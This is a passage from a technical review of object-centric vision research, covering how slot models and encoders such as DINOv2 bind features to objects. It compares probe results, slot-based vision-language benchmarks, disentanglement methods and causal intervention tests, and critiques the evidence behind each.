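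Geusen and Konukoglu also compared encoders on ADE20K, using final-layer features. With k-means, MAE scored an FG-ARI of 0.336, compared with 0.273 for DINOv2 and 0.354 for DINOv3. With a probe tested on same-class pairs, their AUCs were 0.836, 0.833 and 0.871, respectively. This MAE had trained only on COCO. An encoder that learned from the same images by matching different views of each one scored lower than MAE on both measures, at 0.298 and 0.801, but it trained for fewer epochs.

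MAE thus seems to be weak mainly at representing class. That would explain why it did poorly in Li and colleagues' test, where nearly all the pairs could be separated by class, and much better when the objects belonged to the same class. Li and colleagues' ranking of encoders probably reflects how well each one represents class more than how well it separates individual objects.

### Training an encoder with masks

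If ordinary training separates objects only weakly, a different training objective might separate them better. Geusen and Konukoglu adapted LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder to give similar outputs for different views of one image. Their version uses a mask for every object during training to compare objects instead of whole images. The trained encoder doesn't need masks.

They also added an instance loss. A small network turns the features of each patch i into a vector yᵢ of length one, and the loss for that patch is

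ℓᵢ = −(1/|Pᵢ|) Σₚ log [ exp(yᵢ·yₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(yᵢ·yₐ/τ) ]

Here p runs over Pᵢ, the other patches of the same object, a runs over all the other patches in the image, and τ is 0.1. The loss falls when a patch's vector is close to those of its own object and far from all others, including those of other objects of the same class. Finally, they pasted objects into other photographs so that the encoder could not rely on an object's usual surroundings.

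| Training on COCO | FG-ARI | AUC on same-class pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole images | 0.287 | 0.802 |
| Objects compared across views | 0.312 | 0.822 |
| With the instance loss | 0.409 | 0.851 |
| With pasted objects as well | 0.422 | 0.851 |
| The same, with superpixels instead of object masks | 0.381 | 0.845 |

Most of the improvement in clustering came from the instance loss rather than from the masks alone. DetCon, an earlier method trained with the same masks but a different loss, scored only 0.303.

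The last row gives the results of training with superpixels, which are regions of similar colour found by a simple algorithm. A typical image had hundreds of them. This training still produced about 70% of the full improvement in FG-ARI (0.094 of 0.135) and nearly all the improvement in AUC. Much of the gain may therefore come from teaching the encoder to distinguish neighbouring regions, whether or not they are objects.

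The test cannot rule this out, because its pairs were not matched for distance. The AUCs are also not far above the 0.79 that nearness alone achieved on COCO, although the datasets differ. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

Geusen and Konukoglu also tested the encoders on video, following an object from frame to frame by matching the most similar patches. Their longest-trained model scored 0.683 out of 1 for how well the tracked mask fitted the object, compared with 0.715 for DINOv3, 0.664 for DINOv2 and 0.577 for MAE. These encoders all learned from still images. Training on video might help, because the parts of an object usually move together. *Objects as Addresses* lists pretrained video models as still to be tested.

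### Instance, nearness or class?

An encoder can distinguish two identical-looking buses only by position, so relying on position is compatible with grouping by object. An encoder that uses position to tell objects apart would group two distant patches on one bus together, but not two nearer patches on different buses.

Some attention heads in pretrained vision encoders group features by object. *Objects as Addresses* calculated each patch's attention address, the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention strength. For example, a patch that attends equally to columns 2 and 4 has an address at column 3. The paper used 215 photographs, each containing several people, to test whether these addresses indicate if two different body parts, such as a head and a torso, belong to the same person. When same-person and different-person pairs were matched for distance and direction,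 DINOv2's addresses distinguished them with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for its patch features.

They also pasted identical copies of a zebra into photographs. Each copy had its own address, shared by all its patches. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's moved by only 1.0. They measured this at layer 10 of 12, so a late layer can still separate identical objects, even though the red-car probe merged them near the end of a larger DINOv2 model.

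Tartaglini and Lepori found that same-object probes also did better when an object's outline ran unbroken from patch to patch, even when nearness and surface appearance were controlled. This suggests that encoders separate objects using some of the same cues people do.

Whether features group by class or by individual object depends on which part of the network is examined. DINOv2's late features seem to encode mainly class and only faintly individual identity, while selected attention heads separate individuals much more clearly. For a photograph of two zebras, clustering the final features should produce a single cluster covering both animals more reliably than a separate cluster for each.

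## What does a slot reveal about the object it covers?

A slot model produces a mask and a vector for each region of an image. The mask shows which part of the image the slot covers, and anyone can check it against the image. The vector is harder to check, but it is usually all that a later classifier or language model receives. A mask could outline a dog exactly while the slot's vector held too little information to tell the dog from a cat. Researchers test what a vector contains by training probes on it, or by connecting it to a language model and asking questions about the image.

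### Predicting properties from slots

In 2022, Dittadi and colleagues checked both masks and vectors on computer-generated scenes. They trained four slot-based models on each of five datasets and froze them. They then trained a small network to predict each object's properties, such as colour, shape and position, from a slot. The same network was used for every slot, so it could succeed only if all the slots stored properties in a common format.

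Slots have no fixed order, so the researchers had to decide which slot to score against which object. Their main method chose the pairing with the smallest total prediction error. This tests whether some slot describes each object, but not whether that slot's mask covers it. A slot whose mask covers one cube gets full credit if it describes another. Pairing slots with objects by their masks gave broadly similar results.

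The network predicted most properties accurately. Models with a higher adjusted Rand index (ARI) also gave more accurate predictions on every dataset and for every property, and ARI was generally a better guide to this accuracy than reconstruction error. Part of this link is unavoidable, because a network that gives one set of properties per slot cannot describe two objects that share a slot.

The researchers gave one object in each test scene a colour, shape or texture that the models had not seen in training. New colours and shapes usually left the ARI of the masks about the same, so the models could often still find the unfamiliar object. Predictions made from the slot vectors also held up for the unchanged objects, but often became much worse for the altered one. This was not simply because the network making the predictions had never learned the new colour's name, since the researchers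 left colour out of the scoring in scenes with a new colour. Retraining that network on the altered scenes brought no clear improvement, so the slot itself probably no longer described the object well.

### Better masks without better answers

Results on photographs are less clear. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, used slots as the visual input to a language model. They first trained a small connecting network to translate slots into a form the language model could use, then trained it and the language model together on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. They could then test the system on many question sets without retraining it for each.

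FT-DINOSAUR, one of the models, fine-tunes its DINOv2 encoder as it learns slots, while the older DINOSAURv2 keeps the encoder frozen. The table compares them with two other slot models built on DINOv2. The comparison uses Phi-2, a language model with about three billion parameters. VQAv2 is a large set of questions about photographs, and SugarCrepe tests whether a model can pick which of two similar captions fits an image.

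| Slot model | Mask overlap (mIoU) | VQAv2 accuracy | SugarCrepe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-DINOSAUR | 34.5 | 61.0 | 70.9 |
| mFRESA | 30.6 | 65.8 | 77.2 |
| DINOSAURv2 | 27.3 | 63.8 | 76.0 |
| StableLSD | 24.5 | 62.1 | 72.9 |

FT-DINOSAUR produces the best masks of the models compared but answers questions least accurately. Singh and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.2 between mask overlap and VQAv2 accuracy, and conclude that mask scores are a weak guide to how useful the slots are.

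However, the correlation rests on only four models, one of which (mFRESA) is the researchers' own. If the two rankings were unrelated, all 24 possible orderings would be equally likely, and 11 of them give a correlation of −0.2 or lower. Without FT-DINOSAUR, the remaining three models rank in the same order on masks and on answers, and the correlation becomes 1.

The choice of language model matters too. With the larger Qwen2-7B, FT-DINOSAUR trailed DINOSAURv2 by only 0.1 points on VQAv2 and led on SugarCrepe by 81.2 to 78.2. The evidence shows that good masks do not guarantee an informative vector, but not that the two are generally unrelated. Dittadi and colleagues found a strong link between them on simpler scenes, using a much larger number of trained models.

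Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on COCO, which is fairly small compared with DINOv2's training data, made FT-DINOSAUR's features less general. If so, the training that improved the masks also made the features that go into the slots worse.

### What a language model loses

Dey and colleagues used a similar set-up to compare slots with the patch features the slot models start from. The next table gives their results for DINOv2 with the language model Vicuna-7B. POPE questions are about whether an object is present, GQA questions combine several steps, many CV-Bench questions are about spatial relations, and RefCOCO tasks require the model to locate an object from a description.

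| Visual input | POPE | GQA | CV-Bench | RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch features | 86.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| DINOSAURv2 slots | 82.6 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 35.5 |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots | 82.3 | 56.5 | 54.7 | 45.1 |
| GLASS slots | 82.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 39.7 |

The slots did worst at locating objects, which is surprising for a method designed to isolate them. This is probably because the language model receives only the vectors, not the masks. FT-DINOSAUR did best of the three on this test, so its sharper masks may have helped its slots encode where objects are.

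Dey and colleagues describe the disadvantage of slots as consistent across all settings, but their results include a few exceptions. With the smallest language model, which has half a billion parameters, GLASS slots scored 46.7 on CV-Bench, compared with 44.3 for patch features. With a seven-billion-parameter model from the same family, patch features scored higher, at 63.8 compared with 60.4. A larger language model seems better able to use the extra detail in the patches.

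Patch features also have an advantage because there are more of them. A photograph yields hundreds, while these models normally use seven slots. To control for this, the researchers retrained the language model on vectors that the slot models' decoders had rebuilt from the slots alone, one for each patch. With DINOSAURv2, the POPE score was still only 82.2. The number of vectors therefore doesn't explain the loss, and some information must disappear either when the slots are formed or in the decoder.

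### Averaging the patches instead

To find out where the information goes, Dey and colleagues kept each slot's mask but replaced its vector with the average of the original DINOv2 features inside the mask. They trained linear probes to predict the category and position of each object in COCO photographs. In the table, R² measures how well the probes predict horizontal position, and 0 means they do no better than always predicting the average position.

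| Model and number of slots | Category, slot | Category, averaged patches | Position R², slot | Position R², averaged patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2, 7 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 7 | 49.1% | 61.2% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 64 | 66.4% | 74.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| FT-DINOSAUR, 144 | 68.9% | 77.7% | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Turning a region into a slot can discard information that a plain average would keep, but this depends on the model. FT-DINOSAUR's slots fall 12 points short of the averages on category, while DINOSAURv2's slots match them almost exactly. Dey and colleagues conclude that slots discard this information, which is true of FT-DINOSAUR but not of slots in general.

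The fine-tuned encoder may be the cause instead. FT-DINOSAUR's slots are computed from its fine-tuned features, while the averages come from the original DINOv2, so the comparison changes both the features and how they are summarised. Averaging FT-DINOSAUR's own features under the same masks would separate these effects.

Using more slots raised every score in the table, but this probably doesn't mean that the vectors describe whole objects better. COCO photographs contain fewer than ten labelled objects on average, so a model with 144 slots must split many of them into pieces. The scoring procedure also has more slots to choose from when it matches one to each object. Going from 64 slots to 144 didn't consistently improve results on the language-model tests.

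With seven slots, neither kind of vector gave an object's position well, probably because slots often merge objects in crowded photographs.

The averaged features also let the researchers test the masks on their own. When the language model received averaged DINOv2 features, it scored 58.5 on CV-Bench with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 56.2 with DINOSAURv2's. On POPE, it scored 83.0 and 82.4. Better masks therefore improved the answers when the features came from the same encoder. This fits the results of Singh and colleagues if FT-DINOSAUR's weaker vectors outweighed the benefit of its masks. However, the category probe did slightly worse with FT-DINOSAUR's masks than with DINOSAURv2's.

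### An uneven test of grouping

Dey and colleagues also argue that slots are worse than patch features at separating objects. Using 500 COCO photographs with at least five labelled objects each, they predicted whether pairs of patches belonged to the same object. They used Li and colleagues' same-object probe for patch features, and for slot models they checked whether both patches had gone to the same slot.

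| Method | Large objects | Medium objects | Small objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch features with probe | 71.1% | 79.6% | 79.2% |
| FT-DINOSAUR slots | 75.4% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| DINOSAUR slots | 68.3% | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| GLASS slots | 69.0% | 67.2% | 62.1% |

The comparison favours the patch features, because the probe learned from human outlines of objects in ADE20K, while the slot models learned to group features solely by reconstructing them. FT-DINOSAUR still did better than the probe on large objects.

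The results show that patch features contain information about objects that the slots don't use, but not that someone without labels would get better groups from patches than from slots. A fairer test would compare slots with unsupervised clusters of the same patches, or train a probe on both.

Dey and colleagues point to one advantage of patch features that doesn't depend on the labels. The probe scores each pair of patches, so a user can raise the threshold to separate small things or lower it to join them into larger ones. A slot model gives only one division of the image.

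### When a few slots are enough

On some tests, seven slots do almost as well as the full set of 196 DINOv2 patch vectors. Singh and colleagues also tested a "blind" system that received random noise in place of the image. Its score shows how many questions the language model can answer by guessing from the wording. The last column of the table, calculated from their results with Phi-2, gives the slots' improvement over the blind system as a share of the patch vectors' improvement.

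| Test | Blind | 7 slots (DINOSAURv2) | 196 patch vectors | Improvement retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 64.9 | 81.8 | 82.0 | 99% |
| SugarCrepe | 49.4 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 81% |
| GQA | 38.2 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 77% |
| VQAv2 | 44.7 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 72% |
| NaturalBench | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 | 37% |

Slots keep nearly all the information needed to tell whether an object is present, but much less of what is needed to answer NaturalBench questions. These questions come in sets designed to make guessing ineffective, and they depend on matching properties to objects and on relations between objects. Slots are meant to solve the first of these problems, although even the patch features do badly on this test.

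Slots look better when the network that uses them is small. Karimi Mamaghan, Papa and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Object-Centric Representations in Visual Question Answering*, trained 684 question-answering networks on 15 kinds of image representation. Large pretrained encoders performed about as well as the best slot models, but they typically needed more computation and a larger question-answering network. Adding slots to a pretrained encoder reduced both requirements and gave comparable or better accuracy. Dey and colleagues object that the researchers trained and tested these networks on the same datasets, and that the networks only had to choose from a short list of answers. For VQAv2, the 17 possible answers were yes, no and the numbers from 0 to 14.

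*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether slots help a network handle new combinations of familiar properties. The researchers generated scenes in three styles and reserved some combinations for testing. In the CLEVRTex style, the combinations of shape, size and material give 192 possible objects. The researchers held back 20% of these and trained on 80%, 40% or 20% of the total. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about scenes made only of held-back objects, for question-answering networks with two and five layers.

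| Combinations seen in training | Patches, 2 layers | Slots, 2 layers | Patches, 5 layers | Slots, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Slots helped the two-layer network considerably, but the five-layer network much less. The benefit was mostly limited to this style of scene. In the other two styles, slots changed the two-layer network's accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.6 points, and the five-layer network's by between −3.5 and +0.4. Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better in the harder settings, but for the five-layer network that conclusion rests on differences of less than half a point.

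The small number of vectors does not by itself explain the benefit. When the researchers used k-means to reduce DINOv2's 256 patch vectors to seven cluster centres, the two-layer network lost between 3 and 17 points on CLEVRTex. However, the slot models had already trained on images from the same generated dataset and DINOv2 had not, so some of the advantage may come from that extra training.

Even a perfect description of each object would not have solved the problem. Kapl and colleagues gave another network the true properties of every object instead of an image. It correctly answered nearly every question about familiar combinations, but after training on the smallest set of combinations, it struggled to reach 80% accuracy on new ones. Some failures on new combinations therefore come from the network that reads the representation.

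Together these studies suggest that slots discard detail but make what remains easier to use. A large language model performs worse with slots because it can extract more from the original patches, while a small network benefits from having the information already grouped by object. A simple probe is more like the small network, so a slot may be convenient to inspect even when it is a worse input for a powerful model. However, no probe can recover a property that the slot has lost.

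### Letting a segmentation model separate the objects

Rubinstein and colleagues argue that researchers no longer need slots to separate objects, because segmentation models already do it better. They instead place each outlined object on a grey background, enlarge it to the size of the original image, and encode it separately. The resulting vector cannot contain anything about the rest of the scene, except what can be inferred from the outline. It also loses the object's position and size in the image, so a system that needs these must store them elsewhere.

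Rubinstein and colleagues tested whether this helps a classifier ignore misleading backgrounds. After encoding every region, the system must choose which one to classify. In one version, it chose the region for which the classifier gave the correct label the highest probability. This requires knowing the label, which is impossible in ordinary use, and it gives the classifier several chances to be right. They present it as a way to measure the quality of the separated objects, not as a practical method. In the other version, the system chose the region on which a group of classifiers was most certain.

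The table shows CLIP's accuracy on four datasets with misleading backgrounds or surroundings. For Waterbirds and UrbanCars, the figure is the accuracy on the worst-performing group of images.

| Dataset | Whole image | FT-DINOSAUR masks, no label | Segmentation masks, no label | Segmentation masks, with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6 | 83.8 | 86.8 | 96.0 |
| ImageNet-9 | 91.9 | 84.0 | 88.6 | 95.2 |
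| ImageNet-D | 17.6 | 52.4 | 60.4 | 68.0 |
| UrbanCars | 87.2 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 100.0 |

Separating the objects in an image is not enough if nothing identifies the relevant one. The segmentation model's masks were at least as good as FT-DINOSAUR's throughout, but choosing the right region without the label was difficult, and on ImageNet-9 the system did worse than CLIP did with the whole image.

Separating objects from their backgrounds can also help explain a classifier's errors. CounterAnimals is a dataset that pairs photographs of animals in their usual surroundings with photographs of the same species in unusual ones. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the unusual photographs. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background from both sets, a gap of 8.5 points remained. They conclude that reliance on the background doesn't explain the whole gap, because the animals in the unusual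 photographs are also harder to recognise in themselves.

Segmentation models learn from labelled masks, but that matters little to someone who only needs a separate vector for each object. For that person, slots would need another advantage, such as vectors that are easier to read.

### Separating the properties inside a slot

An ordinary slot may mix its object's properties, because nothing in its design separates them. In *Neural Systematic Binder*, Singh, Kim and Ahn (2022) tried to separate them with a method called SysBinder, which builds each slot from several blocks, shorter vectors that should each hold one property. The model can then represent a new combination of properties as a new arrangement of familiar blocks instead of an unfamiliar slot.

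Like Slot Attention, SysBinder starts each round with slots competing for image features. It then splits each slot's update into equal segments, one per block. A separate small network updates each block using only that block's segment, so the blocks do not exchange information at this step.

Each block also has its own memory of learned vectors called prototypes, c₁ to c_K. After the update, SysBinder replaces the block b with a weighted average of these prototypes:

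b′ = Σₖ wₖcₖ  with  wₖ = exp(b·cₖ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(b·cⱼ/√d)

Suppose a block has two prototypes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), and its current value is (3, 1). The prototypes get weights of about 0.997 and 0.003, so their weighted average, which becomes the block's new value, is (3.99, 0.01), almost exactly the first prototype. Because a block can hold only mixtures of its own prototypes, it has little room for several unrelated properties. Training uses no labels, so a person still has to work out afterwards which property a block encodes, such as colour.

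To check the separation, researchers use three scores called disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. They first match slots to objects by their masks and train a probe for each property. Informativeness is the probes' average accuracy. The other two scores depend on how much each probe relies on each block. Disentanglement is high when each block matters for only one property, and completeness is high when each property depends on only one block:

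Dⱼ = 1 − H(properties | block j)  and  Cₖ = 1 − H(blocks | property k)

H is the entropy of the normalised importance values, scaled so that an even spread gives 1. Suppose a slot has four blocks, of which two share colour equally, one holds shape and one is unused. Each block in use has a disentanglement of 1 because it matters for only one property. Shape has a completeness of 1, but colour has only 0.5 because recovering it takes two blocks.

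The SysBinder paper reports that its method separates properties much better than earlier slot methods, including on textured scenes. Recombining blocks also let the decoder draw combinations of properties that were absent from the training images.

Blocks still contain continuous numbers. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) turns them into discrete concepts by comparing them with a stored collection of examples distilled from SysBinder-style blocks. Users can look through the collection to see what a concept covers, and can revise it, for example by merging two entries that both mean "red". Because the concepts are discrete, intermediate cases, such as a colour between red and orange, have to go under one entry or the other.

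### Directions within a slot

Cutting every slot into equal blocks may not suit the way slots store properties, so *LinSlot* first examines whether ordinary slots already have a simple structure. If they do, changing any object from red to blue should move its slot in roughly the same direction.

To test this, the researchers generated pairs of images that differed in one property of one object. Subtracting the object's slot in one image from its slot in the other gives the direction of the change. They then used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the direction from another pair in which a different object changed in the same way. A similarity of 1 means the two directions are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

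| Slot model and dataset | Same change | Different properties |
|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention, CLEVR-Easy | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| SLATE+, CLEVR-Tex | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CODA, MOVi-C | 0.22 | 0.10 |

SLATE+ and CODA are slot models with more powerful decoders. The datasets become more realistic from top to bottom. The researchers also took a direction from one object, added it to another object's slot, and decoded the result. The second object changed as expected, for example from red to blue.

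The researchers conclude that this additive structure is fundamental to slots. The evidence supports this conclusion well on simple scenes, where a linear probe should be able to read many properties. The evidence is much weaker on MOVi-C, which uses scans of real objects. The researchers attribute the low similarity there to slots that split or merge objects. That may be right, but it would mean the directions are least reliable where the masks are poor.

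LinSlot uses this structure to find blocks after finding the slots. It projects each slot s onto a set of learned directions uₖ, which gives the vectors (s·uₖ)uₖ. The blocks then compete for these vectors, much as slots compete for patches. LinSlot rebuilds the slot by summing one contribution from each block, and training penalises any difference from the original.

On the two simpler CLEVR datasets, LinSlot scored higher than SysBinder on disentanglement, completeness and foreground ARI. On the textured one, its disentanglement and completeness were about equal to the best method's. In one set of tests, it scored 0.97 for disentanglement but only 0.73 for completeness, so most of its blocks represented a single property, but some properties were spread over several blocks. Changing only one of those blocks might change the property only partly.

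All of LinSlot's experiments used computer-generated scenes with a short list of known properties. Photographs contain many properties that nobody has listed, such as a dog's posture or the wear on a shoe, and neither SysBinder nor LinSlot shows that blocks would separate those. LinSlot also has no explicit place for the background or for properties of the whole scene, such as lighting.

### Features without objects

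Sparse autoencoders also break a vector into more readable pieces, but they do so without separating objects. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here b is a fixed vector, and most of the amounts aᵢ are zero. If a direction's amount is large mainly on patches that show fur, a researcher may label that direction "fur". The method works on an existing encoder, so it doesn't require retraining the network with slots.

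If a researcher decomposes the patch features of a photograph of two brown horses into directions, patches on both animals may activate the same directions for "brown", "fur" and "horse". These directions show what each patch contains, but not which patches belong to the same horse. If the researcher instead decomposes a single vector for the whole image, the binding problem returns, because the list of active directions does not show which colour goes with which shape.

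A slot, by contrast, can keep the two horses apart, but its numbers have no labels. The two methods could complement each other, for instance if researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on slot vectors or added up an autoencoder's features within each object's mask.

A direction in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary also typically stands for one value, such as "red", while a block should hold every value of a property, such as all the colours. *LinSlot* argues that sparse autoencoders therefore fail to capture whole properties. Grouping their directions might help, but the existing method assumes that each property is absent from most vectors. This doesn't suit slots, because almost every object has a colour, a shape and a size.

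## Does the network use the object structure found in it?

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but later layers may not use it. Suppose a classifier stores two numbers for each photograph, g for how much grass it shows and c for whether it shows a cow, and computes its "cow" score as 2g. A probe can read c perfectly, yet changing c never changes the score. Encoders such as DINOv2 aren't trained for one particular task, so their features probably contain a lot of information that any given classifier doesn't use.

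Attention weights don't settle the question either. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments on language models in which researchers drastically changed the attention pattern without changing the prediction. Removing the words that received the most attention often made little difference to the answer, and removing words that received little attention sometimes made it much worse.

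Intervening on a representation directly tests whether the network uses it. But an unchanged score can wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use the representation, because networks often hold the same information twice. If the score were the larger of two identical copies of c, it would change only if both were deleted. Kadem and Zheng describe this redundancy as common among attention heads.

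### Removing, swapping and replacing

To remove a feature direction u of length one from a vector h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

If h is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A value of zero may never occur in the network's normal use, so the output may change simply because the input is strange. Researchers therefore often insert the average value over many images instead, which they call mean ablation. For slots, too, an average slot is a safer substitute than a row of zeros.

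Even careful removal of object information disturbs the network, so its effect should be compared with that of an equally large change elsewhere. Suppose h has 1,024 numbers and a length of 32. Its component along a random direction is typically about 32/√1024 = 1. If its component along the object direction is 10, deleting that direction moves the vector ten times as far as deleting a random one, so a larger effect could be due to the size of the change alone. A fair control adds a random vector of length 10. A stricter control makes a change of the same size along a direction known to encode something else, such as texture, because later layers may barely respond to most random directions.

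| Intervention | Evidence that the network uses the information | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a slot or direction | The output gets worse | Remove another slot of similar size, or make an equally large change in a random direction |
| Swap it between two objects | The output switches to the other object's property | Swap it between two objects that share the property, which should leave the output alone |
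| Replace it with one from another image | The output changes to a value predicted in advance | Insert one from an image that should give the original output |

Swaps and replacements usually give stronger evidence than removals, because we can predict the particular wrong answer they should cause. General damage can make a network fail, but it would rarely make the network output the colour of one specific other object.

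Retraining is a weaker test. In *Object-Centric Latent Action Learning*, Klepach, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) used a probe to pick the slots that best predicted a simulated robot's actions, then trained a new model on only those slots. This recovered about half of the performance lost to moving backgrounds. The result shows that a new model does better without the other slots, but not whether an existing model had been using them.

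### Shuffling the binding signal in DINOv2

The main intervention on object structure in an ordinary vision encoder comes from Li and colleagues, who used their same-object probe to alter the features of DINOv2-Large. They assumed that each patch's features are the sum of a part that describes the patch and a part that binds it to its object. To estimate the binding part, they multiplied the features by the weights of the trained probe:

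b(x) = h(x)W

They shuffled these binding vectors among the patches of the same image at layer 18, where the probe did best. This is gentler than deleting them, because every vector still comes from a real patch. In a second test, they used human-drawn masks to move each patch's binding vector towards the average for its object.

They then trained new linear classifiers on the final layer for two tasks. Semantic segmentation labels each patch by category, so two horses count as one region, while instance segmentation outlines each horse separately. The table gives the overlap between the predicted and correct regions (mIoU). The last column is DINOv2's main training loss, where lower is better.

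| Change to the binding vectors | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.0 | 31.4 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.2 | 28.2 | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 | – |

Shuffling the binding vectors lowered the instance segmentation score by 20% and the semantic segmentation score by 11%. Only instance segmentation requires separating individual objects, so we would expect its score to fall more if the binding vectors help to separate them.

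However, the shuffle probably harmed the features more generally. Semantic segmentation doesn't require telling two horses apart, so it should have suffered little if the binding vectors held only information about which object each patch belongs to. Knowing which patches belong together might help to label them, but a simpler explanation is that the shuffle also moved category information around. Li and colleagues trained their probe on pairs that category alone could nearly always separate, so its weights probably pick out a lot of that information. They acknowledge that they are assuming the features split cleanly into two parts.

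They also don't report a control in which they shuffled an equally large component unrelated to objects. Without one, the higher training loss is hard to interpret, because DINOv2's training had already reduced this loss and almost any large disturbance at layer 18 would raise it.

The improvement from inserting the true grouping is even weaker evidence. Averaging features within human-drawn masks adds the objects' outlines to the features, and a newly trained classifier can learn to use them. The gain of 1.9 points shows that such a classifier benefits from better grouping, not that DINOv2 was using the grouping it already had.

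Li and colleagues also looked for evidence that the network itself uses the object signal. On an image of two identical cars and a boat, they compared the probe's score for each pair of patches with the attention between those patches in the next layer. The correlations in two middle layers were 0.16 and 0.20. They take this as a sign that the model uses the signal when it allocates attention, and they find the modest size unsurprising because attention has many other roles. But correlations this small account for only 3 to 4% of the variation in attention, and they could arise because neighbouring patches often attend to each other and usually belong to the same object. Li and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between object binding and performance on later tasks.

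Singal names a causal account as the clearest remaining step and suggests intervening on positional information.

### A comparison with random heads

Tartaglini and Lepori did include a random control in their study of how the grouping arises. They looked for attention heads that respond when an outline continues from one patch to the next. They slid one patch along the edge of a blob, measured how much attention it received from its neighbours, and divided this by the attention it received when rotated in place. A ratio of 8 means a head attends eight times as strongly when the outline is unbroken. Most heads with high ratios were in the first four layers.

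For each layer, the researchers replaced the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads up to that point with their averages and measured how much the accuracy of a same-object probe dropped. They did this for images of whole blobs and for images with scrambled patches, which had no outline to follow. The difference between the two drops measures how much the heads matter for outlines in particular. They repeated the test with 20 random sets of heads, each with the same number of heads per layer as the original set.

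The chosen heads were typically more selective than the random sets in at least one layer of each model. This test is easy to pass by chance. If the 12 layers were independent, a set of heads with no special role would land in the top quarter of the random sets in at least one layer about 97% of the time. But some random sets probably included heads that also track outlines, which would make the control harder to beat. Tartaglini and Lepori call their results positive but somewhat preliminary.

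The outcome in this experiment was also a probe's accuracy, so it can show that certain heads help create the information about objects, but not that the network's output depends on that information.

### Which slots influenced the answer?

A system that answers questions from slots can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Asked about the colour of a cup, it might have a slot that covers the cup exactly but take the answer from the slot for the table. Singh and colleagues designed a score for their slot-based vision-language models that penalises this, called attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA):

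AwGA = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · IoU(Topₖ(Aᵢ), Gᵢ)

N is the number of questions, and 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) is 1 if the answer to question i is correct and 0 otherwise. Gᵢ is the region covered by the objects needed to answer question i, and k is the number of those objects. Topₖ(Aᵢ) is the region covered by the k slots that most influenced the answer, and IoU measures the overlap between the two regions. An older score, grounded accuracy, measures the overlap regardless of which slots influenced the answer.

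To estimate a slot's influence, they computed the gradient, which measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in the slot. They tested eight slot models on 10,000 questions about photographs. The table shows three of the slot models with the language model Qwen2-7B.

| Slot model | Accuracy | Grounded accuracy | AwGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAURv2 | 68.5 | 33.2 | 12.4 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 65.2 | 36.3 | 15.4 |
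| mFRESA | 71.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 |

Across all eight models and two language models, grounded accuracy was between 31 and 41%, while AwGA was between 11 and 16%. Dividing each score by accuracy gives the average overlap on correctly answered questions. For mFRESA, this overlap falls from 58% to 22% when only the most influential slots are counted. This suggests that the slots covering the relevant objects are often not the ones that influence the answer most.

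Some of the drop comes from how the score treats split and merged objects. If two slots each cover half of a cup and the model uses both, the score counts only one of them, and the overlap can't exceed 0.5. If one slot covers both objects that a question asks about, the score must add a second slot, which is likely to be irrelevant. Singh and colleagues penalise splitting intentionally, but a low score therefore doesn't always mean that the answer came from the wrong place.

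Gradients can also miss causal effects. Suppose a slot's value s is 3 and the output is the smaller of s and 1. A tiny change to s doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is 0, but setting s to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The integrated gradients method handles this case better. It averages the gradient along the path from a baseline (here 0) to the actual value and multiplies the average by the distance, which gives 1/3 × 3 = 1.

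When Singh and colleagues tried integrated gradients on six of the models, the AwGA scores fell from 11.5–13.9% to 7.6–9.5%, and the ranking of the models stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.77). AwGA may therefore be useful for comparing models, but the scores depend too much on the attribution method to be a good estimate of how often a model uses the right slot. A direct test would replace one slot at a time with an average slot and check whether the answer changes. With seven slots, this would take only seven more runs per question.

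### Interference from the background

Dey and colleagues tested two vision-language models that receive ordinary patch features, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-2.5-VL. They took the nouns from each question, located the matching objects with a detector, and blacked out the rest of the image. Accuracy on POPE, which asks whether an object is present, rose from 80.5 to 81.7% for LLaVA and from 78.7 to 81.9% for Qwen. Blacking out the rest of the image should not have improved accuracy if the models already used only the relevant objects.

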